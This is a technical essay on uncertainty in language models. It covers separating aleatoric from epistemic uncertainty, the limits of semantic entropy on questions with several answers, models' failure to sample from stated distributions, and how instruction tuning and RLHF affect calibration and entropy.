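Suppose a model is asked to name one side of the fire triangle. It answers heat, fuel or oxygen with equal probability, and phrases each in one of two equally likely ways. The entropy over the six strings is 2.58 bits. Semantic entropy groups the strings by meaning, which removes the 1 bit due to phrasing. The other 1.58 bits remain because heat, fuel and oxygen are different answers. A program could merge them only if it had a list of the correct answers, and it could then check the model's answer against that list without using entropy.

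### Three right answers against one wrong one

To say how much of the remaining spread is ignorance, we need a standard for how spread out the answers should be. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, take it from Wikipedia, by counting how often each right answer appears together with the subject of the question. For the fire triangle they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, or shares of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They treat these shares as the true distribution p\*, and compare it with the model's distribution p:

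−Σ p\* log p = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part, which no amount of knowledge would remove. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\* log(p\*/p), which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

The table applies this to three imaginary models. All three face the same question, so the aleatoric uncertainty is always 1.58 bits.

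| Model | Heat | Fuel | Oxygen | Smoke | Output entropy | Epistemic uncertainty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all three components | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Believes the answer is smoke | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 5.1 bits | 3% |
| Nearly always says oxygen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.16 bits | 3.1 bits | 100% |

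One model spreads its probability across all the right answers and is never wrong. Its entropy is more than six times that of the model that favors a wrong answer, so anyone who checked the highest-entropy answers first would start with the correct ones.

Heat and fuel are both correct, compatible answers, so the even split between them is not a sign of internal conflict either.

### Why one output distribution is not enough

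Tomov and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty from its output distribution alone. For any output distribution, the true distribution might be identical, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. Because the output is the same in both cases, no formula that uses only the output, including semantic entropy, can tell them apart.

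A model asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* might split its probability evenly between Elsa and Anna, and both answers would be right. The same split would mean that the model was guessing if the question were which of the two has magical powers.

High entropy guarantees some ignorance when a question has exactly one right answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. If a model gives its three options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the right one gets at most 0.4, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.32 bits. A model can still have low entropy and be wrong on a particular question, but Tomov and colleagues show that confident errors must be rare if the model is good on average and often confident. This explains why entropy did well on collections such as TriviaQA, and why those results may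 not carry over to other questions.

### Tests on questions with several answers

To test whether they carry over, Tomov and colleagues calculated true answer distributions for 468 questions from MAQA, whose questions have several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous. They scored each measure by how often it ranked the more epistemically uncertain of two questions first, on the same scale as AUROC. The table shows averages over the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

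| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on internal activations | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Semantic entropy fell close to chance even though it excludes differences in wording. On the questions with the widest true distributions, the relationship reversed, and higher entropy tended to go with lower epistemic uncertainty.

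These results depend on what counts as ignorance. The model that nearly always answers "oxygen" is right every time, yet by this definition it has 3.1 bits of epistemic uncertainty because it doesn't name heat and fuel as often as Wikipedia does. The definition also explains part of the reversal, since a narrow distribution can't match a wide one. Tomov and colleagues found similar shares in other text collections, but this doesn't show that a knowledgeable model should reproduce them, and whether it does is irrelevant to someone who wants only one right answer.

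Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Why Don't You Know?* by judging only whether each response is acceptable. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one right answer. The third is the single-answer question with a key detail removed, so the right response is to ask what the person means. They used GPT-5 to rewrite the questions and had people check the results.

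The researchers then tested 16 uncertainty measures on five instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each measure by how much the remaining responses improved as they discarded the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several right answers, while average token entropy scored 0.593 and 0.405. Both scores were thus about 30% lower on questions with several right answers, a much smaller drop than the near-collapse in Tomov and colleagues' tests. When a model has learned none of the right answers, its guesses still tend to vary, so entropy remains somewhat useful for finding errors.

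When a question had several right answers, uncertainty scores rose even for correct responses, while ambiguity in the question had the opposite effect. If a model chooses evenly among N right answers, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of log N, so the score grows with the number of right answers the model can give.

When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one reading and answered it consistently instead of dividing probability among the possible readings, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the collection of that name, also found that questions with several right answers reduced the AUROC of uncertainty measures much more than ambiguous questions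 did.

Entropy can be high when a question is clear but the model knows many answers to it. It may also be low when nobody could answer the question without more information, so a system that asks for clarification only when entropy is high will miss many cases where it should ask.

### Tasks that call for chance

When a task asks for a random choice, the task itself specifies the true distribution, so there is no need to estimate it from Wikipedia. Toney-Wails and Wails, whose coin and die results were discussed earlier, gave ten such tasks to GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model, with and without words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every response was a possible outcome, so the models had interpreted the tasks correctly. In separate conversations, they also explained the probabilities correctly. But even with the explicit wording, the entropy of their outputs differed from the correct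 value by more than 30% in all ten tasks.

Asking for randomness didn't reliably raise entropy. A fair draw from a pack of cards has an entropy of 5.70 bits. Adding "uniformly at random" to the request raised GPT-4.1's entropy from 2.44 to 3.49 bits but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.29 to 0.06, and DeepSeek then drew the seven of hearts every time. The models' figures are rough because a card's name takes several tokens.

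In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) removed this source of error by using models with public weights. For every integer in a range, Ansari calculated the probability that the model would write that integer and then stop. These probabilities give the answer distribution directly, except that they omit a few unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens. For a random integer from 1 to 30, the correct entropy is 4.91 bits. The table converts some of Ansari's results to bits.

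| Model | Entropy of base model | Entropy of instruction-tuned model | Favourite number after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.82 | 4.61 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.87 | 3.74 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.85 | 2.70 | 14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.71 | 0.15 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | 0.005 | 17 |

The distribution over numbers became less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared. The base and tuned versions had different prompts, because a base model needs a few examples to continue, but both had to begin their answer at a fixed point. The base models' high entropy is close to the correct value, so it does not show ignorance here. Since there was no right number to know, Gemma's low entropy after tuning does not show knowledge either.

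A model can fail to sample from a distribution even when the prompt states the probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so it was partly following the instruction. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

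Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. For some of the tested distributions, the logits of the top two options differed by 14. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the company's interface allows at most 2.

The error can also make entropy too high. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5 1.5B was told that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, so its entropy was 0.91 bits when the correct value was 0.05. The prompt was clear and contained everything the model needed, but the model failed to turn the probability it had read into a probability for its next token. Training that rewards outcomes the model produces too rarely partly fixed this, lowering the probability of heads to 0.041.

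Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 probability distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten models failed on all 15. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families understood the requested distributions but did not sample from them correctly.

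Forecasts are a more practical case, because the available information may leave the outcome open. This is hard to study with real outcomes. If a journal accepts a paper, we still don't know whether its chance of acceptance was 60% or 90%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses simulated worlds in which the exact probability of each outcome can be calculated from the information given to the model. In one example, a memo about a submitted paper implies an 86% chance of acceptance. A perfect forecaster who read the memo would still have an entropy of 0.58 bits, all of it aleatoric. Dai and colleagues scored the probabilities that models reported, but the exact probabilities could also be used to test token entropy.

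### Attempts to separate the two kinds

A single output distribution can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so any method that tries to needs more information. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) gets it by adding different clarifications to the question and comparing the answers. Suppose a model divides its answers to "Who won the World Cup?" evenly between two countries, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If it always names one country when the question specifies the men's tournament and the other when it specifies the women's, all of that entropy came from the ambiguity of the question. If its answers are still evenly split after each clarification, the entropy came from the model's uncertainty about the answer. The method can also reveal an ambiguity that didn't show in the original answers because the model settled on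 one reading, provided that the clarifications include the other.

Iterated prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts one of the model's answers into the prompt as a possible answer and asks the question again. The method assumes that a model that has learned that both Elsa and Anna are right should not change its probabilities much after seeing "Elsa", while a model that has not learned the answer is likely to repeat the suggestion. It measures the mutual information between successive answers, which is how many bits of information one answer gives about the next. With two equally likely answers, this is 0 bits if the suggestion has no influence and 1 bit if the model always repeats it.

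The method relies on suggested answers having little effect on a model's output when the model has learned the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because misleading text in a prompt often changes a model's answer. In their tests on the three instruction-tuned models, iterated prompting averaged 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on MAQA and 0.58 on AmbigQA. It did no better than semantic entropy on MAQA and AmbigQA, the two datasets its designers intended it for.

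A team at POSTECH, a university in South Korea, looked for the extra information inside the network. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that contain several worked examples of a task followed by a new case. They treat the model as inferring from the examples which task φ it has to perform, and divide the entropy of its answer y accordingly:

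H(y) = I(y; φ) + average H(y given φ)

The mutual information I(y; φ) is the epistemic part, due to doubt about the task. The average entropy that would remain if the task were certain is the aleatoric part. To estimate it, they follow four steps:

1. Find the attention heads that carry information about the task. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers shuffle the labels of the examples, restore one head's normal activation at a time, and measure how much this changes the probability of the right answer. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.
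2. Run the model on the prompt of interest and add up the outputs of these heads at the last token. The result is the "self-function vector", which represents the task as the model has understood it from this prompt.
3. Add the vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network, and calculate the new output distribution.
4. Take the entropy of the new distribution as the aleatoric part, and the difference from the original entropy as the epistemic part.

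The formula averages over many possible tasks, but the researchers use a single vector because they found that more vectors made little difference. The subtraction therefore only approximates mutual information. It can be negative, for instance, which mutual information can't.

Chung and colleagues tested the method by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They raised aleatoric uncertainty by giving some examples wrong labels, or by varying how many example questions had two right answers instead of one. They raised epistemic uncertainty by rephrasing the new question and inserting odd characters. Simulations with artificial data suggested that these changes separate the two kinds well in large models but often raise both in small ones.

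A good measure of aleatoric uncertainty should change with the number of two-answer examples and wrong labels, but not with rephrasing. When the number of two-answer examples varied, the rank correlation for Llama 2 7B was 0.64 for the new method and 0.51 for ordinary output entropy, while semantic entropy moved in the wrong direction, at −0.28. With wrong labels, the new method's correlation for Llama 2 70B was 0.80 against 0.73 for output entropy on questions about word meanings, but 0.73 against 0.77 on classifying news articles. Rephrasing affected the new measure less than output entropy in the Llama models. In Qwen2.5 7B it affected both almost equally, with correlations of 0.289 and 0.295, so the method barely separated the two kinds of uncertainty there.

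The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reported the team's statement that performance was consistent from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the published figures are less consistent. From the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.29 in the test with two-answer examples and rose from 0.17 to 0.80 in the test with wrong labels on questions about word meanings.

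The method also needs access to the model's activations and a prompt with worked examples, and the layer and number of heads must be tuned separately for each model. Chung and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice, classification and mathematics tasks, so it is unclear whether it works on a plain question with several right answers, such as the one about the fire triangle.

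## Are the probabilities still calibrated after instruction tuning?

Entropy can rank answers well even when a model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the entropy value in bits is then inaccurate too. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but its top answer is right only 70% of the time on such questions. Its entropy is 0.29 bits, while a calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an entropy of 0.88 bits.

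Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly. Instruction-tuned models are usually less well calibrated, and mostly too confident. Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes this, partly because they use "calibration" to mean several different things.

### Early observations

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. It compared the probability a model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

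The result depended on the format. A model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise it could divide its probability among several wordings of one answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, since even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

A brief side experiment tested an RLHF model trained from the same base model. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions.

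OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It plotted the probability the model gave to each of the four options against how often options with that probability were correct. The pre-trained model had an ECE of 0.007, so its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training with RLHF, the ECE was 0.074. The plots show the total effect of post-training, but not which part of it caused the change.

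An ECE calculated over all four options can make a model look less overconfident than it is. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.95 and is right 75% of the time. If we count only the chosen option, as Kadavath and colleagues did, the ECE is 0.20. If we count all four, we also include the three rejected options, which have an average probability of 0.017 and are right 8.3% of the time. Their gap is 0.067, which brings the ECE down to 0.10.

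*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration only for the option each model chose, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its choice a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability, so calibration can differ greatly even between two models from the same company.

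### Why predicting text should lead to calibrated answers

An option letter is a single token, and base training directly adjusts single-token probabilities. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated about the meaning of an answer it can phrase in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation and tests it on a large scale.

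One way to measure calibration is to group sampled responses by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If six out of ten responses name Canberra, the confidence is 0.6. A model is calibrated in this sense if, on questions where its most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right 70% of the time.

The argument begins with a model that fails this test. Suppose that its top answer is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it has a probability of 0.7. Base training minimises log loss, which is the average surprisal of the text that actually came next. This model could lower its loss with a simple rule: whenever the top answer has a probability of 0.7, multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and multiply the probability of everything else by 4/3. The top answer would then have a probability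 of 0.6, and the loss on these questions would fall by

0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.03 bits per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule that adjusts the top answer's probability according to its current value would lower the loss on those questions.

The next step assumes that training has already found any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, since it lowers the loss on a huge amount of text. Earlier theoretical work supports this assumption only in part. Nakkiran and colleagues consider it plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.

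The rule is easy to learn when the network can estimate, at every step, how likely each possible next token is to lead to the top answer. It needs these estimates because a model writes one token at a time and has to start applying the rule before the answer is complete. Suppose the model can begin with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "It's", and that "It's" leads to Canberra 70% of the time. It then has to multiply the probability of "Canberra" by 6/7 and that of "Sydney" by 4/3, but leave "It's" unchanged, because the two adjustments cancel out on average (0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 1). Once it has written "It's", it has to lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.7 to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network with access to these estimates needs only a small extra circuit to apply the rule.

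The estimates are about the model's own answer, not the correct one. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing the first token. Researchers can check this condition without knowing the correct answers.

Supervised instruction tuning also minimises log loss, so the argument extends to it. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have other objectives, under which lowering an answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 may bring no benefit. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect models trained by these methods to be calibrated, though it doesn't prove that they are miscalibrated.

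The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues also covers only questions that resemble the training data. Miscalibration on TruthfulQA would not contradict it, because a model that repeats a misconception as often as people do may fit the text well and still be wrong.

### More than 650 evaluations

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues used base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two factual datasets were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose questions were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The two mathematical datasets were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct, which contains mostly competition problems. The prompts asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and ran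 more than 650 evaluations in all.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. A base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary enough to reflect its low accuracy.

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities that models gave to option letters in multiple-choice questions. A small model may handle that format badly and still produce a sensible spread of answers to an open question, so the two findings are compatible.

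Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. To see which kind of tuning was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and a version with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one base model and its tuned versions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO.

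A separate experiment tested the theory's central condition. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong, from the question alone. They did this for all three response styles on GSM8K, which gave 15 cases. The base model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. The poor predictions and large calibration errors occurred with step-by-step reasoning, and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

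### Why step-by-step reasoning changes the result

A model that works through a mathematics problem usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so the condition for calibration fails even in a base model. On both mathematical datasets, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times. 30 attempts end in the answer 18, and the other 20 contain various slips and end in different numbers. The model's confidence in 18 is 0.6, which is far too low if the most common answer is right on nearly all such problems. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead.

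The underconfidence applies to the most common answer, which a user sees only by sampling many times. Someone who asks the model once gets 18 with a probability of 0.6, so 0.6 is about the right estimate of the chance that a single response is correct. High answer entropy would then correctly indicate that one attempt is unreliable, though the model may still be able to solve the problem.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Both are sets of mathematics problems, yet no single correction would fix the models' confidence on both.

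### Which part of tuning does the damage?

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the markers that divide the user's messages from the assistant's replies. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU and calculated ECE over all four options, as OpenAI had.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
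|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with tuning, and to 0.220 when the researchers added the template, so most of the increase came from the tuning itself. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model, and the differences between families were also large. GPT-4's ECE after post-training was 0.074, lower than that of any tuned model in the table with its template, although the questions were not exactly the same.

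In a separate article, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame the damage to calibration on what developers choose to optimise. Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They expect standard training to keep damaging calibration as long as developers measure only accuracy.

These comparisons can't separate the effects of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, because the released models combine them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained their own versions of LLaMA 7B. They found that supervised instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF did little further harm, which seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues.

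The researchers measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. They tuned models on two sets of instructions and responses. Alpaca is a synthetic set that an OpenAI model expanded from 175 examples written by people, and OpenAssistant is a set of conversations written by volunteers. Alpaca harmed calibration more, and the harm grew with more passes through the data. On MMLU, one pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later passes made it worse. Tuning also harmed calibration less when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) and left the original network unchanged.

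Much of this is compatible with the theory. The argument about log loss applies to text like the model's training data, but Alpaca's uniform responses don't resemble Wikipedia or an exam. Repeated training on a small dataset can also lower the loss on that dataset while raising it on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for overconfidence in image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Supervised tuning can therefore preserve calibration when the data are varied and training stops early, but using log loss doesn't guarantee it.

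Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that a light round of RLHF need not further worsen the calibration of an already miscalibrated model, but it doesn't show what heavier training would do to a well-calibrated one. They applied RLHF to the version that had completed three passes through Alpaca, so its calibration had already worsened. They also used LoRA for the RLHF, which their own results suggest limits the harm to calibration.

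### When tuning improves calibration

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a more direct exception. The models had to identify what a user wants from a short request, and the researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities in each written reply. Calibration was worse after tuning in five of the eight pairs of base and tuned models, and better in three. For Qwen2.5 3B, the ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

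Llama 3.1 8B was another of the three that improved. Its base version had an ECE of 0.396 on this task, against 0.066 on MMLU in the table above. The probability of a written label depends on how likely the model is to reply with a bare label and on how it might phrase one. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions to reply this way, so tuning may improve this measure by teaching the format. The result is a reason for caution when using the probabilities of written replies, but it doesn't contradict the finding that base models are calibrated over meanings or option letters.

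Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a different error, which tuning often reduces. They compared the entropy of the text that a model generates with its log loss on text that people wrote:

entropy calibration error = entropy of generated text − log loss on human text

The entropy is the average negative log probability per token that the model assigns to its own text, and the log loss is the same average for human text. Generated text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is higher than the log loss and repetitive when it is lower.

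The researchers gave models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and had them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. In base models, the entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer, while the log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Small errors build up because a model that writes one odd token must continue from it. Larger models had almost the same problem when writing prose. At the rate the researchers estimated for a typical case, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

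Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the generated text and raised the log loss on human text. Both changes narrow the gap between the two when entropy is higher than log loss. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 3.2 bits per token and a log loss of 2.6, a gap of 0.6. If tuning brings both to 2.8, the gap disappears, even though the model has become worse at predicting what people write. In some of the largest models, tuning went further and left the entropy below the log loss. This effect varied with model size in different ways across model families.

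A base model can be calibrated on short answers and still have too much entropy over long text. Errors have little chance to build up in an answer of a few words, and entropy calibration doesn't depend on whether any statement is true. Tuning can bring the entropy of generated prose closer to the log loss while making the model overconfident about facts.

### Long scientific answers

Most of these tests used short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

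They first measured the probabilities that models assigned to option letters on four multiple-choice datasets. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern they call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. This doesn't conflict with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in a DPO version of Mistral 7B, since two models from the same family can be tuned very differently.

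ECE can hide polarisation, because a nearly constant probability gives a low ECE whenever it happens to match the model's accuracy. The same probability would give a large ECE on harder questions. Müller and colleagues therefore also examined how the probabilities were distributed.

Müller and colleagues conclude that a polarised model has lost all information about which answers are reliable, and that rescaling can't restore it, but their evidence doesn't support a claim this strong. Probabilities close to 1 can still separate right answers from wrong ones, for example if right answers tend to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99. The overconfident probabilities that Plaut and colleagues measured did help to identify errors. Müller and colleagues calculated AUROC, which measures this separation, but did not use it to judge the methods.

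Models trained to reason at length fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on an option early and give it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out. Their calibration was close to or better than that of the base models. Models from the same developer fell into the same group whatever their size or design, so training methods are a likely cause, but the developers haven't published enough detail to confirm this.

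A second experiment compared four ways of measuring confidence when instruction-tuned and reasoning models write long responses. Only agreement between the final answers of ten responses worked well. Asking a model to state its confidence did not work, and neither did two methods based on token probabilities. Agreement can still mislead if a model makes the same mistake every time, as with the confident errors described earlier.

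Müller and colleagues say this extends Nakkiran and colleagues' result to multi-step reasoning. But Nakkiran and colleagues had already tested multi-step reasoning, partly on the same GSM8K problems, and found that it broke calibration.

Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as right or wrong, so the ten responses could only be split between two answers, whereas wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can be many different numbers.

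Müller and colleagues also summarised calibration differently, using the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. If answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the confidence is too low by 0.2 on average. A model with the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed could therefore score very well on this measure. Correlation isn't the only evidence Müller and colleagues give, since they also judged the calibration plots to be well aligned. But a high correlation only supports using agreement to decide which answers to trust first. It doesn't show that 60% agreement means a 60% chance of being right.

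## How does training on preferences and rewards lower entropy, and can calibration be restored?

Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Training on rewards has a different optimum. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and those answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a sampled answer is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the model towards giving the first answer a probability of 1, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

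### What a reward does to the distribution

Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability for response y, r(y) the reward, π(y) the probability after training, and b the strength of the penalty. RLHF tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − b × KL(π‖p)

which is the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best possible distribution is

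π\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as

b log Z − b × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the starting probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first answer gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and b is 0.5. Multiplying the first answer's probability by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.39, gives 4.43. Dividing all three values by their new total of 4.83 gives probabilities of about 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.48 bits (or, using natural logarithms, from 0.90 to 0.33 nats). If the first answer is still right 60% of the time on such questions, the model's confidence now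 exceeds its accuracy by 32 percentage points.

With a weaker penalty of b = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the first answer's probability exceeds 0.9999.

The formula doesn't always lower entropy. If only the third answer earns the reward and b is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45, and the entropy rises to 1.50 bits. Entropy falls when the reward goes mostly to responses that the model already favoured. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) disputes the common belief that tuned models always lose diversity, since some vary their outputs too much.

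When two responses earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. If the starting model almost never gave one of them, that response therefore stays rare relative to the other. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a model with little variety.

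### What human preferences reward

People tend to prefer responses that a model is already likely to produce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites 2025 research in which annotators preferred responses that had higher probability under base models, even when the responses were matched for correctness. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

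If the bias were the whole reward, so that r(y) = a log p(y) for some positive a, the formula would give

π\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + a/b). If a equals b, the temperature is 0.5 and our three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, even though the reward contains no information about which answer is right.

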